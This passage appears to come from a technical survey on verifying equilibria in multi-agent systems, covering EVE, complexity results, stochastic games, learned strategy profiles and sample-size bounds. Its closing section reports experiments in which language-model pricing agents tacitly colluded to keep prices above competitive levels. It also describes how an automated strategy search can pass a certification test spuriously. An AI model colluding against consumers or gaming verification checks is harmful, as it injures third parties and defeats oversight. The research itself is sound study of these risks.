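N = |St| · 2^(2^|γ₁|) · … · 2^(2^|γₙ|)

states. Gutierrez and colleagues bound the running time of the whole procedure by

2ⁿ · n · (N² · N^(2^|γ₁| + … + 2^|γₙ|) + N).

The factor 2ⁿ counts the possible sets of winners, about a million for 20 agents. The term with the large exponent comes from computing a punishment region. In practice the tool needs to compute each agent's region only once, because the region doesn't depend on who wins.

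The running time is therefore polynomial in the number of states of the original game, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. The number of states may be exponential in the length of a Reactive Modules description.

No algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. E-Nash with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete even for two agents, because it includes the problem of synthesising a system from an LTL formula, which is already that hard. A certifier can, however, avoid goals that need the full power of LTL.

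### Goals that are cheaper to check

In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez and colleagues study a fragment of LTL called *general reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1). Its formulas have the form

(G F ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ G F ψₘ) → (G F φ₁ ∧ … ∧ G F φₖ),

where each ψ and φ describes a single state. The formula requires that if every ψ recurs infinitely often, then every φ does too. Both goals in the running example have this form, with nothing to the left of the arrow, and so does the required property. The promise that B keeps by retaliating, G F servedA → G F servedB, has it too.

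GR(1) formulas do not need the computationally demanding translation into an automaton, because two small counters can be used instead. For the required property, a counter moves from its first state to its second when A gets the service, and back to its first when B does. It completes infinitely many rounds exactly when both agents get the service infinitely often. If the goals and the required property are in GR(1), the running time is polynomial for any fixed number of agents. If the goals are in GR(1) but the property is a general LTL formula, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary LTL model checking.

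GR(1) has no operator for "in the next round", so it cannot express a deadline directly. A modeller can instead store the deadline in the game's state. A counter records how long A has waited, and the game enters a permanent state called "late" if A waits too long. The goal that A is never late then becomes G F ¬late.

Punishment also works for agents that maximise a long-run average. Each state has a *punishment value* for each agent, which is the highest average the agent can secure from that state while the others try to keep it low. The algorithm picks a threshold for each agent from its punishment values and keeps only the moves from which no agent could get more than its threshold by deviating. It then looks for a run that uses only these moves and gives every agent an average of at least its threshold.

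If A and B want the largest possible share of the service, all their punishment values are 0, because each can block the other completely. Every run is then an equilibrium run. Priority access, which lets A get the service even when B requests it, raises A's punishment values to 1, so A must average 1 in every equilibrium. With finite-state strategies, the run ends in a repeating cycle in which B can never get the service, so the answer to E-Nash for the required property is no. If A had unlimited memory, it could let B have the service in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without lowering its own average, and the answer would be yes.

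With averages, a certifier can also check how good an equilibrium is. Gutierrez and colleagues show how to determine whether some equilibrium with the required property gives every agent at least a given payoff. Repeating this test at the midpoint of the remaining range narrows down the highest such payoff, halving the range each time. For shares between 0 and 1, ten tests find it to within 0.001. In the running example, it is 1/2, which the agents achieve by taking turns.

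### Complexity by goal and concept

The table shows how hard it is to determine whether some equilibrium run has a required property. The rows for agents that move in turn come from work by Brice and colleagues and from Brice's thesis. In those rows, the required property is a set of limits on the agents' payoffs.

| Agents' goals | Required property | Moves | Stability concept | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
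| LTL | LTL | simultaneous | Nash, core | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | simultaneous | Nash | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | simultaneous | Nash | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
| Long-run average | LTL | simultaneous | Nash | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average | GR(1) | simultaneous | Nash | NP-complete |
| Parity | payoff limits | in turn | Nash, subgame-perfect | NP-complete |
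| Parity | payoff limits | in turn | strong secure | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average | payoff limits | in turn | Nash, subgame-perfect | NP-complete |
| Energy | payoff limits | in turn | Nash, subgame-perfect | undecidable |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly confirm a yes answer if given the right evidence, but nobody knows a fast way to find that evidence in every case. If the question is whether *every* equilibrium run has the property, these entries move to the class coNP, where the evidence confirms a no answer instead. The other entries stay in the same class for both questions.

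The parity rows list lower complexity than the LTL row, but they apply to goals already expressed as numbers on states. If the goals start out as LTL formulas, translating them takes additional computation that the parity rows don't include.

An agent with an *energy* goal must never let a stock fall below zero. The stock could be a prepaid balance that calls use up and refunds restore. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every game with such goals. For Nash equilibrium, a program can search for a suitable profile and will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise it may run forever. The difficulty is that the stock can grow without limit. If the balance has a cap, the modeller can include the balance in the state of the game, and the goal becomes the ordinary one of never reaching a bad state.

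It is easier for a certifier to check a given profile, such as one from a published protocol. Brice and colleagues compare two copies of the game. In one, all the agents follow the profile, and in the other, a single agent deviates. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gets more in the copy where it deviates. For subgame-perfect equilibrium, the same must hold when the comparison starts after any history. Both checks take polynomial time for parity goals and long-run averages, even if the protocol leaves some choices open. With energy goals, some versions are coNP-complete.

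### Agents that cannot see everything

All these results assume that the agents see the full state of the game and everything the others do. With *imperfect information*, they see only part of this. Gutierrez and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge that the problem is then undecidable for games with more than two players, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every such game whether it has a Nash equilibrium, let alone one with the required property.

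Punishment in this procedure relies on full information, because all the agents have to notice a deviation, know who is responsible and respond together. If the agents have seen different things, the punishers must act on different beliefs about what happened and about what the others know.

The result matters as soon as a third agent joins A and B, because an agent whose request fails can then no longer tell which of the others caused the collision. This game is still easy, since requesting forever punishes both suspects at once. But a certifier cannot expect a general-purpose tool to handle every deployment of this kind.

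One remedy is to change the deployment so that the service publishes a log of who requested in each round, which lets all agents know what the others did. Another is to check a single specified strategy profile, which remains possible without full information if the strategies are finite-state machines and nothing happens at random. Once the certifier fixes the other agents' strategies, a deviator could work out in advance everything it will observe, so an ordinary model checker can look for a run that the deviator would prefer. The next section covers the difficulties that chance adds.

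### EVE and its experiments

EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment) takes as input a game written in the simplified version of Reactive Modules, an LTL goal for each agent, and an LTL property. It translates the goals with an existing tool, builds the combined game, and solves the parity games with PGSolver, another existing program. The experiments below date from 2020 or earlier. The protocol and robot tests ran on a desktop computer with a 3.2 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory.

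Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with PRALINE, which computes Nash equilibria for simpler kinds of goal, and MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. One test was a *gossip protocol*, in which several managers each hold a copy of the same data. A manager either serves clients or exchanges updates with the others, and its goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. The table gives running times in seconds, with a two-hour limit.

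| Agents | States | EVE: any equilibrium | EVE: E-Nash | PRALINE: E-Nash | MCMAS: E-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 26.74 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.42 | 3.51 | 547.97 | 3,257.56 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.30 | 35.80 | over limit | over limit |
| 6 | 64 | 16.63 | 633.68 | over limit | over limit |
| 7 | 128 | 203.05 | over limit | over limit | over limit |
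| 8 | 256 | 4,697.49 | over limit | over limit | over limit |

MCMAS was fastest with two or three agents, and EVE was much faster than the others with four or more. The comparison, run by EVE's developers, somewhat favours EVE because the other two tools cannot solve E-Nash directly and had to solve a larger game with two dummy agents. However, EVE was also faster than PRALINE at determining whether any equilibrium exists, which needs no dummies. With seven agents, PRALINE took 5,156 seconds.

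Faster computers do not help much against this growth. Going from seven agents to eight multiplied EVE's running time by 23, so a machine ten times as fast would still have taken longer with eight agents than the original machine took with seven. The number of states in the game also matters. In a second protocol, where agents vote on who may update a shared data item, the game with eight agents has only nine states, and EVE answered E-Nash in 486 seconds.

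The tools can also give different answers for the same game. In a test with three agents, EVE found a Nash equilibrium while PRALINE and MCMAS reported that none exists. All three results were correct, because the tools define strategies differently. In EVE, a strategy can depend on the actions other agents took, whereas in PRALINE and MCMAS it can depend only on the resulting states. In another test, MCMAS found equilibria in games with 6 and 9 states but missed the one in a game with 12, because its strategies have no memory. A certificate that relies on such a tool should therefore record what the tool allows a strategy to observe and remember.

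The experiment closest to a physical deployment has two robots on a square grid, which could represent a warehouse floor. They start in opposite corners, and each robot's goal is to reach the other's starting corner. They must move one square at each step and cannot enter squares with obstacles. The required property is that they never occupy the same square at the same time, although neither robot has this as a goal.

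Whether a safe equilibrium exists depends on the obstacles. In one 4 × 4 layout, only one robot has room to move back and forth between two squares while the other passes. Gutierrez and colleagues report that this layout has no equilibrium in which both robots arrive without crashing. Such an equilibrium does exist in a layout where both robots have room to wait.

EVE solved five random layouts for each grid size, with these average results:

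| Grid | Obstacles | States | Seconds to find any equilibrium | Seconds to answer E-Nash for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 15 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| 4 × 4 | 6 | 40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| 5 × 5 | 10 | 94 | 4.73 | 22.51 |
| 6 × 6 | 15 | 155 | 9.53 | 32.32 |
| 7 × 7 | 21 | 228 | 17.69 | 48.90 |

The time for E-Nash grows 14-fold between the 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 grids, although the number of states only slightly more than doubles. The model stores positions as binary numbers, and a coordinate needs two bits on a 4 × 4 grid but three on a 5 × 5 grid. The safety formula compares the robots' positions bit by bit, so the extra bit makes the formula longer and its automaton slower to build.

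Gutierrez and colleagues consistently found that translating the goals and the description of the game into a parity game takes most of the time, while solving the parity game is comparatively quick. A modeller could shorten the safety formula by adding a variable, crash, to the game that is true whenever the robots share a square. The formula would then be G ¬crash for a grid of any size.

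## Checking systems that involve chance or are known only from samples

EVE works with games in which the same actions in the same state always have the same result. This doesn't fit agents built on language models well, because they choose their actions partly at random and call services that sometimes time out. When outcomes depend on chance, an agent can only try to maximize its chance of success, and a certifier may not know the underlying probabilities.

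### Concurrent stochastic games

A *concurrent stochastic game* is a concurrent game structure whose transition function gives a probability for each possible next state instead of naming a single one. Once every agent has a strategy, the game becomes a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, define an agent's payoff as the probability that the resulting run satisfies its LTL goal γᵢ:

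payᵢ(σ) = Pr(the run of σ satisfies γᵢ).

The definition of Nash equilibrium stays the same. However, when payoffs are probabilities that someone has to estimate, it often makes sense to ignore very small gains. A profile σ is an *epsilon-Nash equilibrium* if, for every agent i and every alternative σ′ᵢ,

payᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ≤ payᵢ(σ) + ε.

The *exploitability* of a profile is the most that any single agent could gain by deviating from it. A profile is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium exactly when its exploitability is at most ε.

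Suppose that requests in the running example can time out. If only one agent requests the service, it gets it with probability 0.9, and otherwise nobody does. A and B take turns, starting with A, and use the forgiving kind of retaliation described earlier, in which the turn passes only when its holder has got the service. Both then reach their goals G F servedA and G F servedB with probability 1, because an endless run of timeouts has probability 0.

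Tests are finite, so a count again has to replace the goals. Let each agent's goal be to get the service at least 45 times in 100 rounds. Successful requests go alternately to A and B, so A reaches its goal if at least 89 of the 100 requests succeed, and B if at least 90 do. By the binomial distribution, A's payoff is 0.703 and B's is 0.583. Neither agent can gain by deviating, so the exploitability is 0. While it is B's turn, B requests in every round, so interfering would only delay A's own next turn.

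The certifier requires both agents to reach their goals in the same run. The probability of this is also 0.583, because A succeeds whenever B does. In general, the agents' separate payoffs do not determine the probability that both succeed. If two agents each succeed with probability 0.6, both might succeed in as many as 60% of runs or as few as 20%.

### Searching for an equilibrium can be impossible

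In games without chance, an algorithm can always answer E-Nash, though it can take a very long time. Hyland and colleagues study the same question for games with chance, asking whether a game has a *pure* Nash equilibrium (one whose strategies involve no randomness) that satisfies the required property *almost surely* (with probability 1). They prove that no algorithm can answer this for every game, even when there are only three players and they move in turn. An earlier proof needed nine players, and they found problems in a later one that claimed to need only five.

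The proof turns a simple computer program into a game. The program has two counters and can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 or test whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it ever halts. In the game, one player simulates the program and represents each counter's value by the number of times they go round a loop. Each trip round the loop changes the other two players' chances of winning. Those two can leave at any step and take a fixed chance of winning instead, and the probabilities are set so that both are willing to stay only if the simulation is correct. The program therefore runs for ever if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which the simulation almost surely never halts.

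The simulating player may have to remember counter values of any size. If every strategy has limited memory, there are only finitely many profiles to try, and the question becomes decidable:

| Strategies allowed | Does an equilibrium with the property exist? | Is a given profile an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite or infinite memory | undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete (finite memory) |
| Myopic: agents see states but not each other's actions | undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete (finite memory) |
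| k-bounded: at most \|St\|ᵏ memory states | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No memory | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The running example has four states, so each agent may have up to four memory states if k = 1. Forgiving alternation needs only two memory states, which record whose turn it is.

A limit on memory weakens the resulting claim because it also applies to deviations. No agent can gain with a strategy inside the limit, but an agent that remembers more might. This matters for a language model with a long context, which can store far more than a small model of the service allows. The limit can also exclude good equilibria. In a two-player example by Hyland and colleagues, player 2 never wins in any equilibrium without memory, but a little memory allows an equilibrium in which each player wins with probability 1/3.

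### Checking a given profile

A certifier who already has a specific profile avoids the undecidable question. Hyland and colleagues first compute each agent's payoff from the Markov chain. Then, for each agent in turn, they fix the other agents' strategies, which leaves a *Markov decision process*, in which one agent makes decisions and chance determines the rest. An algorithm can compute that agent's highest achievable probability of success. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent's highest probability exceeds its current payoff. If the certifier allows a difference of up to ε, the same calculation checks for an epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

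*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies this problem for games with a fixed number of rounds, in which each agent wants to reach one of its target states. Such games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and *backward induction* constructs one by solving the last round first and then working back to the start. With infinitely many rounds, nobody knows whether even a Nash equilibrium always exists for such goals.

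Rajasekaran and Vardi find that checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium is probably easier than checking for a Nash equilibrium, even though subgame perfection is the stricter condition. The first problem is in PSPACE, while the second is EXPTIME-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. The two would be equally hard only if PSPACE and EXPTIME were the same class, which few computer scientists expect.

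The reason is that subgame perfection can be checked one decision at a time. At each point, the algorithm checks whether an agent would gain by changing a single action and then returning to the profile. If no single change helps at any point, neither does any longer deviation. This shortcut fails for Nash equilibrium because the profile may prescribe bad play at points the agents never reach if they follow it. A deviator could go there and then improve on the prescribed play several times in a row, so the algorithm has to work out the deviator's best plan from the last round backwards. That can take a long time even if the game has a short description, since it takes only 20 binary digits to write that the game lasts a million rounds.

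### PRISM-games

If the certifier knows all the probabilities, PRISM-games can do much of this checking. According to PRISM, the tool supports turn-based games, simultaneous-move games and some games with real-time clocks. For simultaneous moves, it computes subgame-perfect Nash equilibria (to within a small error) that maximise the sum of the agents' payoffs. PRISM's release notes show that version 3.2 added correlated and fair equilibria in November 2023 and that version 3.2.2 followed in January 2026.

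This is consistent with the undecidability result because the tool addresses a different problem. It searches for an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff and allows agents to randomise, whereas E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether any pure equilibrium has the required property. A certifier can check whether the strategies the tool returns have that property, but if they don't, another equilibrium still may.

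A high total can also come from an unequal outcome. If A and B each want the largest share of the service, the total is the same whether they take turns or A gets every round. The fair equilibria in version 3.2 address this problem. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also report that the older methods become inefficient as the number of agents grows.

The certifier rarely knows the exact probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) presents a method that lets the modeller give a range for each probability and computes what holds in the worst case, including for Nash equilibria with the highest total payoff. The paper implements the method in PRISM-games and tests it on large benchmarks.

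In the running example, suppose the certifier knows only that a lone request succeeds with probability between 0.85 and 0.95. B's chance of getting the service at least 45 times is then between 0.10 and 0.99. A worst-case guarantee of 0.10 is correct but not very useful, so the certifier would do better to measure the timeout rate more precisely.

### Learning a profile without a model

Sometimes only a simulator or test environment is available, with no model of the system. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, train agents in such an environment by trial and error and then test the resulting profile. Each agent has an LTL goal over finite runs and a threshold for the probability of meeting it. For example, an agent should reach a target without a collision with probability at least 0.75.

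They first turn each goal into a *reward automaton*, which tracks progress as EVE's automata do. For A's goal in the running example, the automaton would count from 0 to 45. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end of the run if the goal is satisfied and 0 if not, so its average reward equals its probability of success. During training the agent also observes the automaton's state, since its best action may depend on how much progress it has made.

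A single reward at the end of a run gives a learner little information. Adalat and colleagues therefore reuse each recorded run, recalculating the reward as if the agent had started at a different stage of its goal. For example, a run in which A gets the service only 40 times counts as a success if A is assumed to have already received it 5 times before the run.

Many learning algorithms also multiply a reward by a factor γ for every round that passes before it arrives. This is harmless if all runs have the same length, but if a run can end early, training may favor a fast success over a more likely one. With at most H rounds, the discounted reward can fall short of the true probability of success by up to 1 − γᴴ. Adalat and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and H = 100 in their pursuit games, so the shortfall can reach 0.63. Keeping it below 0.05 would require a γ of at least 0.9995. They evaluate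 the finished profiles without discounting, so the reported probabilities are unaffected, but the training may have optimized for a slightly different goal.

The comparison covers five families of learning algorithm. One of them, Nash-Q, keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every state and every combination of actions. It treats the estimates at each state as a one-round game and uses an equilibrium of that game to update the estimates for earlier rounds. The exploitability of the learned profile provably tends to 0 if training keeps updating every reachable entry in the table and small errors do not make the algorithm jump between equilibria with different payoffs. The other four families use neural networks and have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

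### How many runs are enough

Once training is over, the profile is fixed, and a certifier can estimate how often it meets each goal by running it repeatedly. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the error. If a fraction p̂ of n independent runs satisfies the goal, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability lies within

w = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of p̂. Solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2w²). For an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence, w = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, so the certifier needs 4,612 runs.

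If there are m agents and all the estimates have to be right at once, the certifier can divide δ by m. The same runs can serve for every agent, and the number needed grows slowly:

| Agents | Error at most 0.05 | Error at most 0.02 | Error at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 4,612 | 18,445 |
| 2 | 877 | 5,478 | 21,911 |
| 4 | 1,016 | 6,344 | 25,376 |
| 100 | 1,659 | 10,368 | 41,471 |

These numbers do not depend on how complicated the agents are or how many states the system has, which makes sampling attractive for language models. But halving the error requires four times as many runs.

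Suppose B's user requires a success rate of at least 0.55. If B succeeds in 58.3% of 5,478 runs, the lower limit is 0.563, and the certifier can confirm the requirement. If the user requires 0.57, the same runs are inconclusive, although the true probability is 0.583. Confirming the 0.57 requirement would take about 13,000 runs.

Hoeffding's inequality is a bad choice for very rare failures, because using it to estimate a probability to within 0.001 would take over 1.8 million runs. To show only that a failure has a probability below 0.001, the certifier needs about 3,000 runs without a failure for 95% confidence, since a failure with a probability of 0.001 would appear at least once in about 95% of such tests.

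All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the profile stays the same throughout. An agent that learns from one run to the next violates both assumptions, and an updated agent needs new tests. The certifier must also use new runs rather than the ones used to choose the profile, because a profile picked for its good results probably did better in those runs than it would on average.

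### Results in eight games

Adalat and colleagues tested their method on eight games. In four of them, a guard and one or two intruders move on a slippery grid. The guard protects a target in the "classic" version and tries to touch an intruder in the "capture" version. In Coins, each agent has to collect a coin of its own colour before collecting one of the other agent's colour. In Stag Hunt, two agents choose between stag and hare for 20 rounds. They have to choose stag together twice in a row and then match each other's choices until the end. In Harvest, four agents each try to collect an apple without being zapped by another. In Territory, two agents race to claim a resource first.

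For each game, they trained five profiles with each algorithm and tested every profile on 1,000 new runs. The table shows the algorithm that did best for any one agent. "Gain found" is the improvement found by a search for better strategies, summed over the agents.

| Game | Required and achieved probability of success | Profiles in which every agent met its threshold | Gain found |
|---|---|---|---|
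| Classic, 2 agents | guard 0.10: 0.979; intruder 0.75: 0.020 | 0 of 5 | 0.000 |
| Capture, 2 agents | guard 0.30: 0.000; intruder 0.50: 1.000 | 0 of 5 | 0.000 |
| Classic, 3 agents | guard 0.50: 0.011; each intruder 0.10: 0.975 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| Capture, 3 agents | guard 0.05: 0.030; each intruder 0.80: 0.969 | 0 of 5 | 0.002 |
| Coins | both 0.40: 0.507 and 0.503 | 5 of 5 | 0.044 |
| Stag Hunt | both 0.90: 1.000 and 1.000 | 5 of 5 | 0.000 |
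| Harvest | 0.80: 0.817; 0.70: 0.608; 0.30: 0.001; 0.20: 0.005 | 0 of 5 | 0.206 |
| Territory | 0.25: 0.923; 0.20: 0.054 | 1 of 5 | 0.031 |

The paper's main results list only the most successful agent in each game, and that agent's figure exceeds 0.9 in six of the eight games. This fits the aim of Adalat and colleagues, which is to satisfy one chosen agent at an equilibrium. A certifier accountable to every user would accept only the profiles for Coins and Stag Hunt and one of the five Territory profiles.

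Some of the failures are unavoidable. In the two-agent capture game, Adalat and colleagues calculate that the guard can guarantee a success rate of about 0.13 against a determined intruder. In any epsilon-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.05, the guard succeeds with probability at most 0.18, so training cannot produce an equilibrium that meets the guard's threshold of 0.30.

Nash-Q, the one algorithm with a proof of convergence, finished only the simplest game, Stag Hunt, and ran out of time after 96 hours on the other seven.

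### Why a failed search does not prove stability

Sampling a fixed profile shows how often the agents succeed if they all keep to it, but not what would happen if one of them changed its strategy. To see whether an agent could do better by changing, Adalat and colleagues freeze all the others and train that agent further.

If the search finds a better strategy, and enough new runs confirm the improvement, the certifier has a lower bound on exploitability. The true value may be higher, because a strategy that the search missed might gain more. If the search finds nothing, the lower bound is 0, which holds for every profile, stable or not.

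Suppose a flaw in B's program makes B stop requesting for good if A starts with one particular sequence of 20 choices, the first of which is a wait. A normally requests in the first round, so even a million ordinary runs would not reveal the flaw. But if A used the sequence, it would have the remaining 80 rounds to itself, and its chance of success would rise from 0.70 to almost 1. There are about a million sequences of 20 choices, and a learner gets no hint that it is close to the right one. A search that tried 10,000 at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding it.

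The two-agent capture game shows that a search can also miss a much simpler improvement. The learned guard never touched the intruder in testing, so its true success rate is at most 0.047 with 95% confidence. Yet the guard has a strategy that succeeds with probability about 0.13 whatever the intruder does. It could therefore gain at least 0.08 by switching, so the profile is not an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.05, although the search found a gain of 0.000.

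The searches were short. In Coins, each agent trained for 1,536 additional steps, compared with about 200,000 in the original training. The tests of the new strategies in Coins, Harvest and Territory used only 32 runs. Adalat and colleagues point out that with so few runs, the error in a measured gain could be as large as 0.52 with two agents and 0.56 with four. Even the total gain of 0.206 in Harvest could be noise. Measuring gains to within 0.05 for two agents would take about 3,500 runs.

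Proving stability requires an upper bound on how much any change of strategy could raise an agent's probability of success. Sampling provides one when all the agents almost always succeed, because no probability can exceed 1. In Stag Hunt, test runs show with 95% confidence that both agents succeed with probability at least 0.95, so neither could gain more than 0.05 by deviating. At that confidence level, the profile is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.05, and no search for better strategies is needed to establish this. In Coins, each agent succeeds about half the time, so the same argument only rules out gains above 0.55.

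When agents often fail, the certifier has to know more about the system. If the certifier knows the other agents' programs and the timeout rate, a model checker can compute the best possible deviation exactly, as it does when checking a given profile. Sometimes the certifier only needs to read the code. For example, A cannot gain against forgiving alternation because B requests in every round of its own turn, which the certifier can confirm from B's program without running it.

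## Handling missing and unwanted equilibria

A certifier who looks at only one of the two answers, E-Nash or A-Nash, can easily misread it. A yes to A-Nash may only mean that the game has no equilibrium, and a yes to E-Nash leaves room for any number of bad equilibria. Together, the two answers are unambiguous:

| E-Nash | A-Nash | Meaning | What the certifier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Equilibria exist, and all of them have the property | Certify the property, subject to the assumptions |
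| yes | no | Some equilibria have the property and others lack it | Show which equilibrium the agents will reach, or change the rules |
| no | no | Equilibria exist, but none has the property | Change the rules |
| no | yes | No equilibrium exists | Revise the model or choose another concept |

### Claims that hold because nothing is stable

Suppose two shops let agents set their prices. Agent M's user promises to match the rival's price, and agent D's user wants a different price to stand out. Each agent chooses a high or low price once, at the same time as the other and without randomizing. D could reach its goal by switching if the prices are equal, and M could if they differ, so none of the four combinations is a Nash equilibrium.

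If a game has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is yes for every property, including both "both prices are high" and "both prices are low". These answers are correct but worthless. To detect the problem, a certifier can check E-Nash for a formula that is true on every run, such as "the price is high or it is not". If the answer is no, the game has no equilibrium.

Small changes to the model restore equilibria. If M has to post its price first, D can always choose the other one, and M cannot prevent this. If the agents set new prices every day and each only needs to succeed infinitely often, they can alternate between equal and different prices, and both reach their goals. If they may choose at random, the only equilibrium is for each to pick high or low with probability 1/2. Both prices are then high in a quarter of all runs, so the property that seemed to hold under A-Nash fails in the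 rest.

Another option is the core, which always contains at least one profile when agents have LTL goals. Here it contains all four combinations, because neither agent can guarantee its goal alone. We can therefore correctly conclude from the core that the prices need not both be high, but not what they will be.

### Testing responses that are as rational as possible

Subgame-perfect equilibria can also fail to exist when agents maximise long-run averages. In an example that Brice uses, two agents take turns, and each can stop the game or pass the move to the other. Their average payoffs depend only on how the game ends:

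| Ending | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stops | 1 | less than 2 |
| Agent 2 stops | 2 | 2 |
| Both pass for ever | 0 | 3 |

Suppose agent 1 plans to stop at some point in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If it passes instead, agent 2 can get 2 by stopping, which is better than waiting for agent 1 to stop later. Agent 1 would then get 2 instead of 1, so it would rather pass, and therefore never plans to stop. But then agent 2 gets the most by passing forever, which leaves agent 1 with 0, so agent 1 would rather stop. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

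If we add a Leader who has no moves and gets 0 on every run, the claim that the Leader gets more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium is still true, because the game has no such equilibrium. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos": a strategy can count as good because it leaves the other agents with no rational response. This is most dangerous when an operator uses software to search for a strategy that passes the test, since the search may find one that passes only for this reason.

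Brice repairs this by testing the property on the responses that come closest to being rational. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever has happened so far. The certifier finds the smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists, then checks the property on every equilibrium for that ε. In the example, the smallest ε is 1. One such equilibrium has both agents stop whenever they can, and agent 1 could gain exactly 1 by passing to agent 2. The Leader gets 0 in this profile, so the claim now correctly fails.

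For long-run averages, Brice proves that a smallest ε always exists and that an algorithm can find it by repeatedly halving the search range. The whole problem is P^NP-complete, so an algorithm could solve it in polynomial time if it could call a solver for NP problems. The repair changes nothing for Nash equilibria in these games, or for subgame-perfect equilibria in turn-based games with parity or energy goals, because those equilibria always exist.

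A certificate that uses this repair should include ε. If we apply the same idea to M and D, whose payoffs are 0 or 1, the smallest ε for deterministic strategies is 1. That is the whole range of payoffs, so every profile passes and the test again gives no information about the prices.

### Which equilibrium will the agents reach?

For A and B, the good outcome is possible in equilibrium, but so are starvation and deadlock. Working out which of several equilibria the agents will reach is the problem of *equilibrium selection*. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory". The theory can show that agents could sustain an outcome, but not that a particular group of learning agents will reach it.

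Agents whose developers never consult each other may reach no equilibrium. A and B, for instance, can take turns only if both expect the same agent to start. If each developer picks the starter at random, the agents' expectations differ with probability 1/2. The problem gets worse with more agents. If n agents must take turns in a fixed rotation and each picks its own place at random, the chance that they all pick different places is n!/nⁿ. That is 22% for three agents, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten.

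Giving both agents the same deterministic program does not help. If they start in the same state and receive the same observations, they either both request or both wait in every round, so neither ever gets the service. Instead, each agent can flip a coin in every round to decide whether to request, until exactly one of them gets the service, and they can alternate from then on. The first success takes two rounds on average, but the method works only if both developers adopt it.

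Language models do not reliably find the better equilibrium even in a simple game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, includes a one-round stag hunt. Both players do best if both hunt the stag, but hunting it alone is worse than hunting a hare. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag.

### Stable outcomes that harm outsiders

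Sometimes agents coordinate well, and other people pay for it. Two sellers' agents may both keep prices high because each expects a price war if it undercuts the other. This can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose each seller charges the high price until somebody undercuts, and both charge the competitive price from then on. Let π_c be a seller's profit per round at the high price, π_d its profit in the round when it undercuts, and π* its profit at the competitive price. If a profit one round later counts δ times as much as a profit now, neither seller gains by undercutting as long as

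π_c/(1 − δ) ≥ π_d + δπ*/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (π_d − π_c)/(π_d − π*).

With profits of 10, 15 and 6 respectively, the high price is stable if δ is at least 5/9. The threat works like the retaliation between A and B, but here it sustains a cartel.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave like this. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, sold competing products. In each round, each agent had to maximise its own discounted profit, using up to 100 rounds of its own results and its rival's prices. The agents did not know how demand depended on price. With δ = 0.95, prices settled in all ten runs, after 195 rounds on average, at about $1.80. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92. With δ = 0, so that only the current round's profit counted,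 prices settled at $1.47.

The other experiments varied the agents, also with ten runs each:

| Sellers | Price above $1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one that cares only about the current round | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| One 32-billion-parameter model, one 14-billion-parameter model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient language model, one adaptive Q-learning agent | 8% |
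| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the sellers differed in patience, data or type of algorithm, but not when they ran models of different sizes, in which case the larger model led and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise reports that mixing different language models does not reliably disrupt collusion. The results for three to five sellers are harder to interpret because the table compares every price with $1.47, although the competitive price normally depends on the number of sellers. High prices also don't prove that the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, since one seller might still have gained by undercutting.

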